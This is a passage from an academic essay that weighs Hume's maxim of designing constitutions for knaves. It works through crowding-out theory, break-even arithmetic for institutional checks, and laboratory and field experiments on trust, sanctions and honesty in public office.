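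He then adds a court. Its judges are drawn at random from the same population, so each is honest with the same probability *P*, and they can act only when one of the parties brings a case. An honest judge makes the exploiter pay the victim 3, which leaves her with the 2 that the exploiter promised her. A dishonest judge decides at random and takes something from both parties. He takes an amount *X* from the victim, which leaves her with ½ − *X* on average. The victim goes to court if 2*P* + (1 − *P*)(½ − *X*) > −1, which simplifies to *P* > (2*X* − 3)/(2*X* + 3). If a dishonest judge can take 3.5 from her, she goes to court only if more than 40% of people are honest. That threshold rises to 70% if he can take 8.5, and to about three-quarters if he can take 10.

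Above this threshold, an untrustworthy person knows that his victim would sue and that he would get less in court than the 2 he earns by keeping his word. He therefore keeps it, and nobody uses the court. Dishonest people no longer do better than honest ones in ordinary dealings, so honesty stops declining. Brennan also allows a further appeal to another randomly chosen judge. A dishonest judge in the lower court then has to limit what he takes, because he would lose his gains if the parties appealed.

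It is optimistic to assume that a corrupt judge decides by chance, since he might well sell the verdict to the exploiter, who has the money. If dishonest judges always rule for the exploiter and still take *X* from the victim, the condition for suing becomes *P* > *X*/(*X* + 3). When *X* is 3.5, the threshold rises from 40% to about 54%, so the mechanism still works but needs more honest people.

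Brennan's reply saves the case for constitutional checks by giving up the supposition that everyone is a knave. He calls the Humean procedure he defended in 1985 "unduly restrictive" and sides with Hamilton's remark in the *Federalist* that there is a "portion of honour among mankind". He also admits two weaknesses that he can't satisfactorily repair. First, he assumes that honest people stay honest however large the temptation, but judges face larger temptations than traders do, so a smaller share of them may be honest. Second, somebody has to make sure that judges wait for cases to come to them and don't go looking for people to rob, which again raises the question of who guards the guardians. Brennan answers only that some arrangements demand more virtue than others, and that virtue can be worth economising without being "infinitely scarce".

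## Theory against: what checks cost and how they can change people

The rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile treats the share of knaves in office as fixed, but critics of Hume's maxim doubt that it is. People tend to notice when they work under rules meant for scoundrels, and some may respond by behaving worse or finding other work. Designing rules for knaves could therefore increase the share of knaves in office.

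### How a control can weaken the motive behind good conduct

The economist Bruno Frey gave this objection its best-known form in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), which argued that distrustful public laws risk destroying the goodwill that citizens and politicians have towards the state. *Crowding out* happens when a reward, penalty or control weakens a person's own willingness to act well. Frey still thought a workable constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, but he thought it must also convey a basic trust in the people under it.

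Frey took the idea from social psychologists, who had found that paying people for something they did willingly could make them less willing to do it unpaid. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, mention asylum patients who were paid to make their beds or clean their rooms and became less inclined to do so unpaid. The payment had reduced their *intrinsic motivation*, their readiness to do the job for its own sake. Frey and colleagues argue that commands and regulations can have the same effect, and describe two ways this happens.

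One way checks can change people is by making them feel controlled. Suppose a civil servant has always filed honest expense claims because she thinks it's right, and her department starts to demand a receipt for every bus fare. She now has to be honest whether she cares about honesty or not. If she also kept her old scruples, she would have more reason to be honest than she needs, and would feel what psychologists call "overjustified". She can't change the rule, but she can change her own motive, so she lets it go.

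The other is that people feel unacknowledged. The civil servant may take the new rule to mean that nobody noticed or valued her years of honesty. This hurts her self-esteem, and she stops making the effort. A designer can reduce this reaction without weakening the rule, for instance by applying it to everybody from the minister down and explaining that it implies no suspicion of anyone in particular. That would not help with the feeling of being controlled, since she would still have to produce the receipts.

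Wendt (2026), in *The Conduct of Politics*, describes two more mechanisms. The economist Samuel Bowles argues that incentives can lead people to set aside their ethical judgement while they deal with the incentive. The philosopher Lisa Herzog considers people who will do their share as long as others do theirs. If they conclude from the prevalence of incentives that everyone else is selfish, they stop contributing, and then look more selfish than they are. Vermeule similarly argues that a penalty may lead an official to think that many of her colleagues are doing what it forbids.

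Herzog's mechanism could affect Anna, the mildly altruistic player in Brennan and Buchanan's game, who cooperates only if she expects more than about 90% of partners to cooperate. If a new penalty makes her lower her estimate from 92% to 88%, she stops cooperating. But an enforced penalty also makes exploitation less likely, which should raise her estimate. Wendt cites Hartmut Kliemt for the more hopeful view that safeguards assure well-meaning politicians their efforts won't be futile. Whether a check alarms or reassures people is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether they see it enforced.

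Frey and colleagues also think the damage can spread from controlled activities to uncontrolled ones. The civil servant who no longer cares about her expense claims may take less care with the advice she gives the public, which nobody checks.

### When a rule strengthens good motives

The same theory allows for *crowding in*, where a rule makes a person more willing to act well. According to Frey and colleagues, this happens when people see the rule as supportive, while crowding out happens when they see it as controlling.

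Frey and colleagues name two conditions as the most important for constitutions. The first is participation. People feel controlled when a decision is imposed on them, but feel that their judgement is valued when they take part in making it. Frey therefore recommends popular referendums and initiatives, which let citizens overturn laws and propose their own. The second is the distance between the person who applies a rule and the person subject to it. Frey and colleagues expect more crowding out when the two are in closer contact.

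Frey and colleagues compare two ways of running a tax system. In one, citizens declare their own income, and the tax office accepts their figures unless it can show they are wrong. In the other, the state deducts the tax first, and citizens have to prove they are entitled to get any of it back. Either system can punish cheats, so a lawmaker can show trust by putting the burden of proof on the tax office without giving up penalties. Their evidence that such differences matter comes largely from tax compliance in Switzerland.

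Both conditions complicate the case against Hume's maxim. A referendum gives citizens a part in the decision, but a legislator whose law they can strike down will experience it as a control. Frey's constitution therefore places more trust in voters than in politicians, the people Hume proposed to treat as knaves. The condition about distance also favours many traditional checks. A second legislative chamber or a constitutional court does not supervise a member of parliament's daily work, so on Frey's theory it should crowd out less virtue than close supervision would.

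### How much crowding out it would take

A designer who assumes every official is a knave cannot account for this loss of virtue, because a knave has none to lose. Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, helps explain why this matters. Kornhauser distinguishes asking which constitution would be ideal from asking which would work best for a particular country now. Answering either question requires some theory of how people would behave under each set of rules. Kornhauser largely rejects Brennan and Buchanan's argument for using *Homo economicus* in design even when another model explains behavior better.

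To include crowding out in the break-even rule, let *p* be the share of knaves without the check and *p′* the share with it. *L* is still the damage an unchecked knave would do, *e* the share of it that the check prevents and *c* the check's burden. The expected loss is *pL* without the check and *p′*(1 − *e*)*L* + *c* with it. The check is worth having as long as

*p′* < (*pL* − *c*) / ((1 − *e*)*L*).

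The earlier example assumed that 5% of officials are knaves, that each knave does 1,000 units of damage, and that a check costs 10 units per official and prevents 80% of the damage. If the check changes nobody's character, it cuts the expected loss per official from 50 units to 20. If it turns some honest officials into knaves and raises the share of knaves to *p′*, the expected loss is 200*p′* + 10, since each knave still does 200 units of damage. This equals the original loss of 50 when *p′* = 20%, so the check would have to turn about one honest official in six into a knave before it did more harm than good.

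This assumes that the check covers everything a knave might do. If each knave also does 200 units of damage that no check can prevent, the expected loss is 60 without the check and 400*p′* + 10 with it. These are equal at *p′* = 12.5%. The check reaches that point if it corrupts only about one honest official in thirteen, because each new knave adds damage that it cannot prevent. If crowding out also spreads to uncontrolled activities, as Frey and colleagues expect, the break-even value of *p′* would be even lower.

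| Case | Loss without the check | Loss with it if nobody changes | Share of knaves at which the check stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% are knaves and the check prevents 80% of the damage | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| Each knave also does 200 of damage that no check can reach | 60 | 30 | 12.5% |
| The check prevents only 50% of the damage | 50 | 35 | 8% |
| Only 2% are knaves at the start | 20 | 14 | 5% |

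Each of the last two rows changes one figure in the first. With a weak check, even a little crowding out can outweigh the benefit, because the check leaves most of the damage from each new knave. It also takes less crowding out to cancel the benefit of a check on people who are nearly all honest, because that benefit was small to begin with. Frey's objection is therefore strongest against weak controls on trustworthy people.

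Crowding out can also do harm without creating any knaves. Many officials do more than their duty, and the calculation so far leaves out the value of this extra effort. In the first row, the check gains 30 units per official. That gain disappears if the honest 95% each do about 32 units less of this unrewarded good. An official whose extra effort was worth 100 units would only have to cut it by about a third, and she could do so without breaking a rule. A check seems more likely to fail this way than by turning a sixth of all honest officials into knaves.

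Vermeule describes how the share of knaves could rise even if nobody's character changes. Public-spirited people may dislike working under suspicion and choose another career, while knaves put up with it. Suppose 100 people would take office without the check, 5 of them knaves. Then 75 of the 95 honest people would have to stay away for knaves to become 20% of those willing to serve. With the extra 200 units of damage that no check can reach, 60 would have to. These are large numbers, and a good check should also deter some knaves by making office less profitable for them. Losing honest candidates could still matter for an unpleasant job that only a few honest people want.

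### Kogelmann's defence of strict constitutions

In 2015 Brian Kogelmann found the existing defences of *Homo economicus* inadequate, but in 2023 he defended constitutions written for knaves against the charge that they make people worse. Wendt sets out his two-part reply.

First, Kogelmann argues that politics makes people knaves whatever the constitution. If people lose their virtue because they feel controlled, politicians will lose it anyway, since they have to win elections and satisfy their party and interest groups. If the cause is feeling distrusted, politicians face that every day too, from their rivals, the press and the public. The incentives that Bowles worries about also exist under any constitution, for example when lobbyists call or when members trade votes on one another's bills. Wendt answers Herzog on Kogelmann's behalf that everybody knows politicians want power and fame,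 so nobody learns anything new about them from a strict constitution. He adds that such a constitution may usefully convey that politicians should keep those desires in check.

This is an incomplete answer to Frey. Politicians who already feel controlled may hardly notice one more control, or they may resent it all the more. The choice of a check depends on how much crowding out it adds to what politics would cause anyway, and no argument about politics in general can settle that. But if Kogelmann is right that politics makes knaves, the case for checks is stronger, because more politicians would be knaves even without them. Suppose that political life alone raises the share of knaves from 5% to 15%. The expected loss without the check is then 150, using the figures in the first row of the table, and the check remains worth having until it raises the share to 70%.

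Second, Kogelmann argues that strict constitutions partly counteract the bad influence of politics by cultivating virtue. He relies on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts, and that good lawmakers make citizens good by forming their habits. A politician who has to do the right thing often enough may come to do it willingly. Kogelmann gives three examples. A second chamber and an executive veto force politicians to compromise, so they become more willing to compromise. Limiting the legislature to listed powers accustoms its members to restraint. Judicial review makes politicians respect the constitution, and with practice this becomes a habit. Politicians with wide discretion get less of this training, so Kogelmann thinks anyone who wants virtuous politicians should prefer a strict constitution.

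This contradicts Frey, and the two theories differ on what happens when the constraint is removed. If a legislature abolished its second chamber, Kogelmann's well-trained members should keep looking for compromises, at least for a while. On Frey's theory, they might compromise less than members who had never been forced to, just as the asylum patients did less unpaid work once they were used to being paid. A designer who keeps the constraint permanently may not care which theory is right about the conduct it governs, but she should care which is right about conduct that no rule covers. Wendt points out that there is a lot of such conduct, since politics requires judgement.

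Aristotle also supports this argument less than the quotation suggests. He held that a person acts virtuously only if he chooses the act for its own sake, and someone who compromises because the upper house would otherwise reject his bill does not yet do that. He might learn to respect his opponents or how to obstruct them. Habituation needs some way to turn compromise under pressure into compromise chosen for its own sake, and Kogelmann's examples make this change believable without showing that it happens.

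Frey and Kogelmann may both be right, but about different kinds of checks. Kogelmann's examples are structural limits on what politicians can enact, and none involves paying or fining anyone, whereas the asylum patients received money for particular tasks. Frey and colleagues extend their theory to commands, but a person could plausibly see a division of powers as part of the job and a personal bonus for honesty as an insult.

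### Choosing people before threatening them

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that designers of institutions should begin with the people who are willing to behave well. In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), he criticises the usual strategy as centred on deviants, because it shapes the rules around those who would break them, and proposes one centred on people who comply. Most officials, on his view, spend most of their time thinking about what the job requires, and put their own interests first only if the job harms those interests too much. A designer who threatens everybody with heavy penalties risks making them all think about the penalties instead of the job.

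Pettit therefore recommends using these tools in a set order. Designers should start with screening, which affects who gets a position and which options they have there. A court screens people when it keeps a defendant's relatives off the jury, and a ministry adds an option when it gives honest staff a confidential way to report misconduct. Next come sanctions, preferably ones that fit the reasons a decent official already has, such as the good opinion of her colleagues. Severe penalties come last, for the few people on whom nothing else works. A regulator following this order would first advise a firm that broke the rules, then warn it, then fine it, and only then withdraw its licence.

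Julian Le Grand, a specialist in social policy, applied similar ideas to public services in *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (2003). He calls altruistic people knights and self-interested people knaves. He also calls people pawns if they are passive and queens if they make their own choices. In his account, the founders of Britain's post-war welfare state treated doctors and teachers as knights and the people they served as pawns, while reformers from the 1980s were more willing to assume that professionals were knaves and to treat patients and parents as queens.

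Le Grand thinks it is risky to assume either that people are selfish (knaves) or that they are public-spirited (knights). Knaves exploit a system that relies on knights, and a system built for knaves may demoralise the knights. He looks for arrangements that work tolerably well for both. British general practitioners who held their own budgets in the 1990s had roughly this kind of incentive, because they could keep what they saved but had to spend it on the practice and its patients. A knight could use the money to treat more people, and a knave would get a better surgery. Le Grand is less interested than Pettit in the order of screening and sanctions, but he too wants to restrain knaves without discouraging knights.

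A defender of Hume can reply that screening requires someone to tell the wicked from the righteous, which Hobbes denied was possible. An ambitious knave will study the selection criteria and try to meet them. But screening need not be very accurate to help. Suppose that it costs 5 units and halves the share of knaves from 5% to 2.5%. If each knave also does 200 units of damage that no check can reach, the expected loss is 60 with no precautions, 35 with screening alone, 30 with the check alone and 25 with both. Combining the two helps because screening reduces the damage that checks miss. Without that extra damage, the expected loss is 20 whether the check is used alone or with screening, so adding screening has no net benefit.

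Escalation works well against repeated small harms and badly against a single large one. If a knave does his 1,000 units of damage in ten acts of 100, and the authorities notice and remove him after the second, they prevent 80% of it. That is as good as the check in the earlier examples, and honest officials never encounter the penalty. If he does all 1,000 in a single act, starting with a warning prevents none of it. Pettit's order therefore suits tax inspectors and food regulators, whose subjects misbehave repeatedly and on a small scale, but it would be a poor guard against a military coup. The remaining uncertainty is again about facts, namely how often the authorities notice a first offence and how much damage it does.

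Buchanan wanted rules that rely little on personal restraint, so that nobody needs to expect much of politicians. In *The problem of low expectations and the principled politician*, Schmitt (2022) argues that even when the rules are good, these low expectations degrade politicians' character and the constitution decays as a result. Buchanan had no theory of what a politician should do when he must choose between serving his own interest and protecting a good rule that everybody has already accepted. Schmitt offers a theory of the "Principled Politician" to address this.

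A party leader would lose her position if she defended a court ruling that her own side wanted to ignore, even though the ruling protects everyone in the long run. No check can give everyone in her position a selfish reason to defend every check, so at some point the constitution depends on people who will accept a personal loss to protect it. If years of low expectations have made such people rare, the rules will fail when they are most needed. The enforcement problem would then be worse than Farrant and Paganelli described, because the share of honest enforcers would fall over time. How far expectations shape character is an empirical question, but the logical gap that Schmitt finds in Buchanan does not depend on the answer.

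### Precautions that carry risks of their own

Vermeule has collected objections to constitutional precautions from two centuries of American debate. He sorts most of them under headings from the economist Albert Hirschman, and each heading corresponds to a quantity in the break-even rule.

Some precautions are futile. The conditions that make them necessary may also give the people they bind every reason to ignore them, and leave nobody else with a reason to enforce them. Opponents of the proposed American constitution wanted to forbid a standing army in peacetime. Hamilton answered that Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both been forced to raise troops against insurrections, and that a written ban would likewise give way to public necessity. In the rule, *e* is close to zero in this case, so even a check that imposes little burden is a waste.

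Other checks put something else of value at risk, a danger Hirschman called jeopardy. Hamilton added that a country which could not prepare for war in peacetime would invite invasion. The *Federalist* makes the general point that every power to do good involves "a discretion which may be misapplied and abused". Vermeule infers that the best amount of abuse is more than zero, because a government that nobody could abuse could do little for anyone. In the rule, *c* should include this loss, but advocates of a check often leave it out.

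Perverse precautions increase the danger they were meant to reduce. Crowding out is one example, since it raises *p*, but Vermeule gives others that do not involve anybody's character. Bruce Ackerman, another legal scholar, proposed requiring a president to win larger and larger majorities in Congress to keep emergency powers. Vermeule objects that legislators who know a stricter vote is coming may grant the powers more readily the first time. He also suggests that too many checks may leave a government unable to act, so that people in a crisis welcome a dictator who promises to remove the checks. He acknowledges that the evidence for this, mostly from Latin America, is contested. One critic, José Antonio Cheibub, argues that unstable countries were more likely to choose presidential systems in the first place.

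If Vermeule's dictator is a real possibility, it undermines the minimax defence of the maxim. In the earlier example, a constrained government produced 60 units of benefit at worst, and one with wide discretion produced none. But if the constraints could themselves provoke a dictatorship that produces nothing, the worst result is the same for both, and minimax no longer favours constraint. The designer then has to judge how likely each disaster is, which minimax was supposed to make unnecessary.

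Vermeule also considers dealing with abuses after they happen. In 1928 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state's power to tax was not a power to destroy "while this Court sits". He meant that judges could strike down harmful taxes case by case and leave the rest alone. Like Pettit's escalation, this works only for harms that somebody can detect and put right.

The best argument for a general rule of suspicion may be that officials are bad at weighing risks. If they are too optimistic, or give too little weight to harms that are hard to measure, a crude rule that leans towards caution might do better than their judgement. Vermeule accepts the reasoning as valid, but thinks its supporters consider only the biases that help their case. People often write constitutions just after a notorious abuse, when they are likely to overrate the danger of another. Optimists may be as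 optimistic about the effects of a new check as about doing without one. Whether these biases lead to too much caution or too little has to be established for each kind of decision.

Turley (2015), in *A Fox in the Hedges*, doubts that weighing everything is as neutral as it sounds. He finds Vermeule's key terms vague and thinks the weights given to different risks are often subjective. He also objects to treating constitutional structure purely as a way to reduce risk, because this tends to leave out the values that the structure expresses, such as ordered liberty.

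Vermeule and Turley disagree about presidential appointments. A federal appeals court had barred presidents from filling vacancies without the Senate's consent during breaks within a session of Congress, partly because it feared presidents would stretch the power. Vermeule replied that the ban let a minority of senators keep offices empty, and he suggested allowing appointments in breaks above some minimum length, such as three days or about ten. In 2014 the Supreme Court dropped the general ban and ruled that breaks shorter than ten days are normally too short. Vermeule's method can evidently produce a usable rule. But Turley is right that the method doesn't determine how much to fear a stronger president, and someone who sees a stronger president as a threat to the whole constitutional system may reasonably prefer the ban.

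Changing the numbers shows how much depends on this judgement. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that an officeholder would do 100,000 units of damage. A check that prevents 80% of that damage reduces the expected loss by 80 units, so it is well worth having if its drawbacks amount to 10. If the same check also has one chance in a thousand of provoking an equally large disaster, it adds 100 units of expected loss and is no longer worth having. The risk of catastrophe therefore supports a check only if its advocates can also explain why the check is less likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one.

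## Laboratory experiments on control and distrust

Economists have tried to measure in the laboratory how much goodwill a control destroys. Volunteers play short games for real money, in which one player can trust another and may be able to control him. The players are usually anonymous. If they will meet only once, a player gains nothing by handing over money he is free to keep, so the amount he gives roughly measures how far he is from being a knave.

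### Threatening a fine

For *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) recruited 238 students in a lunch room at the University of Bonn and paired each "investor" with a "trustee". Both started with 10 points, worth about 26 euro cents each. The investor chose how many of his points to send the trustee and said how many he wanted back. The researchers tripled the points he sent, and the trustee then returned as many as he liked. If the investor sent all 10 points and the trustee returned 20 of the 30, both finished with 20.

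In 24 pairs, the investor could only ask the trustee to return a certain amount. In 45 others, the investor could also threaten to have 4 points deducted if the trustee returned less than that. The trustee knew whether the investor had made this threat or had chosen not to.

| | No fine available | Investor threatened the fine | Investor declined to threaten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
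| Average points sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Average points returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's average final points | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Nineteen of the 24 trustees returned something when no fine was available. This supports Hume's remark that the maxim is false in fact, at least for students and small sums. When investors threatened the fine, 10 of the 30 trustees returned nothing. All 15 trustees whose investors chose not to threaten it returned something. Investors who threatened it finished with 9.2 points on average, less than the 10 they would have kept by sending nothing.

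Investors who chose not to threaten also sent more, and trustees tend to return more when they receive more. After adjusting for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach estimate that the threat reduced returns by 4.56 points. This adjustment is more convincing than it would be outside a laboratory, because the trustees knew almost nothing else about their investors.

But the estimate compares a threat with a visible decision not to threaten, which trustees may have seen as a kindness. Someone deciding whether to create the power to fine needs to compare all 45 pairs that had it with the 24 that did not. Trustees returned 8.2 points on average where the power existed and 7.8 where it didn't. Investors finished with 10.7 points where it existed and 11.3 where it didn't. Having the power made little difference overall because trustees' response to restraint roughly offset their response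 to threats. A law that penalises everyone automatically would lose the benefit of restraint, since nobody could visibly decline to use it. Pettit's proposal to hold severe penalties in reserve might keep some of that benefit.

The fine was also too small to control most knaves. A knave, or purely selfish trustee, will return up to 4 points to avoid losing 4, but the investors who threatened the fine asked for about 14 on average, and a knave facing that demand does best to return nothing and pay the fine. The game therefore tested a weak check on a mostly decent group, which is the case where Frey's objection is strongest.

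Trustees reacted mainly to threats that came with greedy demands. Returning two-thirds of the tripled amount leaves both players with equal earnings. When investors asked for no more than that, trustees returned 35% under threat and 43% when the investor declined to threaten, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). When investors asked for more, trustees returned 22% under threat and 60% without it (p = 0.02), and nearly half of the threatened trustees returned nothing. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that sanctions destroy goodwill when people see them as serving greed, but not when they see them as fair. The evidence that fair sanctions are harmless is weaker than the evidence that greedy ones do damage, because only 15 investors declined to threaten, and an experiment with so few could easily miss a moderate effect.

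In a second experiment, Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors diagrams indicating that trustees had returned less when threatened than when not. Of the 50, 34 still chose to threaten, about the same proportion as before. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that the investors wanted to punish cheats even if doing so lost them some money. But some may have doubted that the threat had caused the low returns. If Fehr and Rockenbach are right, people who design constitutions may also favour checks for reasons other than how well they work.

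### A higher floor and a lower average

A fine leaves a trustee free to return nothing, but in other experiments one player can set a minimum that the other has to provide, as an employer might set a minimum level of effort. The minimum raises contributions from people who would have provided less. But people who would have provided more may cut back, sometimes by enough to lower the average. Most of those who cut back say that they felt distrusted and that the minimum restricted their freedom to choose. The average does not fall in every such experiment, and whether it does depends largely on how much people cut back.

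An invented example shows how people could look at the same result and disagree about Hume's maxim. Suppose that, with no minimum, three out of ten people would give nothing and the other seven would give 20 points each. With a minimum of 10, the three knaves give 10 each, while the other seven resent the minimum and give only 15 each. The minimum has raised the lowest gift from 0 to 10 but lowered the average from 14 to 13.5.

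More generally, let *s* be the share of knaves, *m* the minimum, and *d* the amount by which everyone else cuts back. The minimum lowers the average whenever (1 − *s*)*d* > *sm*. In the example, *m* is 10 and *d* is 5, so the average falls if fewer than a third of the people are knaves.

If each missing point does the same harm, the minimum in this example is a mistake. But suppose the harm is convex, equal to the square of each person's shortfall from 20. Without the minimum, the three knaves do 3 × 400 = 1,200 units of harm. With it, all ten people together do 3 × 100 + 7 × 25 = 475 units, so the minimum more than halves the harm even though it lowers the average gift.

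With these numbers, though, the minimum reduces total harm only if knaves make up more than about 8% of the group. If 5 people in 100 are knaves, the minimum raises total harm from 2,000 units to 2,875, because the other 95 people each behave slightly worse. A lower average is therefore a good argument against a check when harm is proportional to misconduct or knaves are very rare, but a poor one when a few extreme cases cause most of the harm.

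### Enforcement too weak to deter

Rules can crowd out honesty through distrust, but also in other ways. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) studied how honesty changes when a court enforces contracts more or less often. Their 154 subjects were students at Berkeley and Harvard, who earned an average of about $15 for 45 minutes.

In their game, the first player decides whether to enter a contract. If she stays out, both players get 50 cents. If she enters and the second player keeps the contract, both get $1.50. If he breaks it, the players draw a card to decide whether the contract is enforced. If it is, she still gets $1.50 and he gets $1.20, because he pays the legal costs. If it isn't, she gets 20 cents and he gets $2.50.

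Let *p* be the probability of enforcement. A selfish second player expects 2.50 − 1.30*p* dollars from breaking the contract, which is more than the $1.50 from honoring it if *p* is below 77%. A first player who knows her partner will break it expects 0.20 + 1.30*p* dollars, which is more than the 50 cents she gets by staying out if *p* is above 23%. Between these two probabilities, first players do better to enter with any partner, so cheats earn more than honest people. Below 23%, a careful first player enters only with someone she trusts, so honest people earn more. Bohnet and colleagues assume that people gradually adopt whichever disposition earns more. They therefore predict that moderate enforcement crowds honesty out and weak enforcement crowds it in, even if nobody feels insulted.

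To test this, they ran five sessions in which players got a new partner every round. The chance of enforcement was 10%, 50% or 90% in the first three rounds and 10% for everyone in the last six. Their figures, added up for each starting condition, show how often second players kept the contracts that first players entered.

| Chance of enforcement in rounds 1–3 | Contracts kept in rounds 1–3 | Kept in round 4, at 10% | Kept in round 9, at 10% |
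|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 of 41 (51%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 50% | 25 of 78 (32%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| 90% | 36 of 42 (86%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The fourth round bears on the dispute between Frey and Kogelmann about what happens when a constraint is removed. Among students who had played under strong enforcement, the proportion of contracts kept fell at once from 86% to 22%. If strict rules teach good habits, these students should have gone on keeping contracts for a while. But many of them had probably kept contracts only because breaking them didn't pay, and three rounds of about five minutes each are too few to form a habit. Students who had played under weak enforcement from the start kept 62%. This fits Frey's view better, though it rests on 13 contracts, and no session with strong enforcement included Harvard students, who were more honest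 on average.

The increase in honesty during the last six rounds is harder to explain by self-interest. At 10% enforcement, a second player could expect $2.37 from breaking a contract and only $1.50 from keeping it. Yet 33 of the 69 second players in these sessions switched from breaking contracts to keeping them, and none of the 33 switched back. Bohnet and colleagues also found that second players were more likely to keep contracts the longer their group had played under weak enforcement.

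Their explanation for the increase in honesty is less certain. In their model, first players can recognise honest partners, but in the experiment first players learned only how many contracts the whole group had kept. A second player might have kept a contract to protect the group's reputation, because first players entered more often after a round in which more contracts had been kept. That motive should have disappeared in the final round, yet the overall share of contracts kept was highest then, at 77%. Reputation mattered much more in a sixth session, where 16 students had the same partners throughout. All eight pairs entered and kept their contracts in the eighth round, but no first player entered in the ninth and last round.

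Bohnet and colleagues conclude that moderate enforcement is worse than weak enforcement, but the players' earnings don't support this. The two players together earn $3.00 if a contract is kept, $2.70 if it is broken, and $1.00 if the first player stays out. Average joint earnings across all pairs in the first three rounds were $2.96 under strong enforcement and $2.67 under moderate enforcement. Under weak enforcement they were only $2.02 even in the last three rounds, after honesty had had time to recover, because first players stayed out nearly half the time. Moderate enforcement therefore led to higher joint earnings than weak enforcement, despite more cheating. The earnings were unequally divided, since a broken contract gave the cheat $1.85 on average and the victim 85 cents.

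A defender of Hume could fairly point out that strong enforcement did best on every measure while it lasted. The experiment is better evidence against weak checks than against strict ones.

### When the person in control expects the worst

The maxim could also do damage by affecting the people who apply it. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) separately varied how much employers trusted workers and how much power employers had to enforce agreements. Each laboratory market had seven employers and ten workers and ran for 15 periods. An employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, and a worker who accepted could then choose any level.

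Under the weakest rules, employers could break their wage promises, and nobody could recognise a previous partner. Stronger rules made wage promises binding. The strongest also let employers recognise their previous workers, so they could reward those who had worked hard. To influence trust, Bartling and colleagues showed employers real decisions from earlier sessions before the market opened. Some employers saw examples of trustworthy workers, and others saw examples of untrustworthy ones.

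Improving the rules produced large gains when trust was high, but little or no gain when it was low. Under the strongest rules, trusting employers offered high wages, learned which workers responded with more effort, and kept offering them high wages. Distrustful employers offered everyone low wages from the start. They never found out who would have responded well, so nothing corrected their low opinion. Under the weakest rules, trust made no difference, because employers rarely paid what they had promised and workers soon stopped believing them.

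Brennan and Buchanan describe a customer who hires a builder she thinks is honest and still signs a strict contract. She combines trust with enforcement, the combination that worked best here. The danger is that people who draft rules for knaves may start to treat everyone they deal with as a knave. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that a complete and perfectly enforced contract would make trust unnecessary, but few real agreements come close to that.

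The strong rules in this experiment also differ from those that critics of Hume usually have in mind. Making wages binding restrained the employer, the more powerful party, and so gave workers a reason to cooperate. A constitution that binds rulers to their promises might similarly encourage the people who deal with them to be honest, whatever it does to the rulers' own motives.

### Sanctions and rewards that people accept

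Some penalties make people behave much better. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group, and a selfish player contributes nothing. Earlier experiments had found that cooperation rises when players can pay to punish those who don't contribute. Fehr and Rockenbach attribute the contrast with their own results to who benefits from the punishment. Someone who gives up money to punish a free rider helps the group, whereas the investors in their experiment used the fine to get more for themselves.

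Rewards can backfire too. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, Bowles describes an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which children under two readily helped an adult reach an object without a reward. After the adult had rewarded them with a toy, they helped 40% less often. Giving a child a toy hardly suggests distrust, so distrust cannot be the whole explanation. The children seem more like the "overjustified" civil servant, who stops needing her own motive once someone else supplies one.

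According to Bowles, behavioural experiments have found ethical motives in virtually every human population, and have found that incentives *sometimes* crowd them out. He suspects that the problem often lies in the relationship between the person who sets an incentive and the person who faces it. An incentive may reveal the setter's greed, distrust or wish to control, or imply that bad conduct is acceptable if one pays for it. He therefore looks for policies in which incentives and ethical motives strengthen each other, and also asks where incentives should play a smaller part. The experiments give some reason to think this approach can work. Trustees were most generous to investors who could have threatened them and chose not to, and contract-breakers became more honest under weak enforcement.

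### From students to officeholders

It is hard to know how far these findings apply to politics. The students in Bonn had never sought power over anyone. If Brennan and Buchanan are right that office attracts people who mean to exploit it, officials will have less goodwill for a check to destroy. The sums were also small. A trustee in Bonn earned about 7 euros on average and risked a fine worth about 1 euro. A minister may stand to gain a fortune or lose a career, and we can learn little from games with such small stakes about how many people would stay honest under that temptation.

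In Fehr and Rockenbach's game, one person imposed the control on another and stood to gain from it. A constitutional rule applies to everyone who holds the office, and the people who wrote it may be long dead, so an official has less reason to take it as a personal insult. The contract game is more like a constitution in this respect, because the chance of enforcement was the same for everyone in the room. Its results depended on which conduct was more profitable, and impersonal rules can change that just as easily as personal ones.

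None of these experiments tests Hume's argument that honour restrains people less when they act as a party. An anonymous student has no reputation to protect and no party to applaud him. Someone who returns 8 points to a stranger in private might still cheat for his party in public.

The losses were also small and roughly proportional to the misconduct. For each extra point a trustee kept, the investor lost one, and no investor could lose more than the 10 points he started with. These games can show how a control changes ordinary generosity, but the strongest argument for the maxim concerns rare acts that do enormous damage. An experimenter would need far more subjects to observe such acts, and could not ethically let anyone commit them.

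## Evidence from governments and other working institutions

Researchers have also studied officials who hold real power and handle public money. These studies are usually less tightly controlled than laboratory experiments, but they provide rough estimates of the quantities in the break-even rule: how many officials are knaves, how much damage a check prevents, and how much the check burdens everyone else.

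### Who wants a government job

Brennan and Buchanan presumed that public office attracts people who mean to exploit it. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested this on 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results. The researchers paid half a rupee per point, so a student who reported all sixes earned 126 rupees, or about $2.80. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied. But honest reports should add up to about 147 points, and only about 1% of honest students would reach 173, whereas 34% of the students in the study did.

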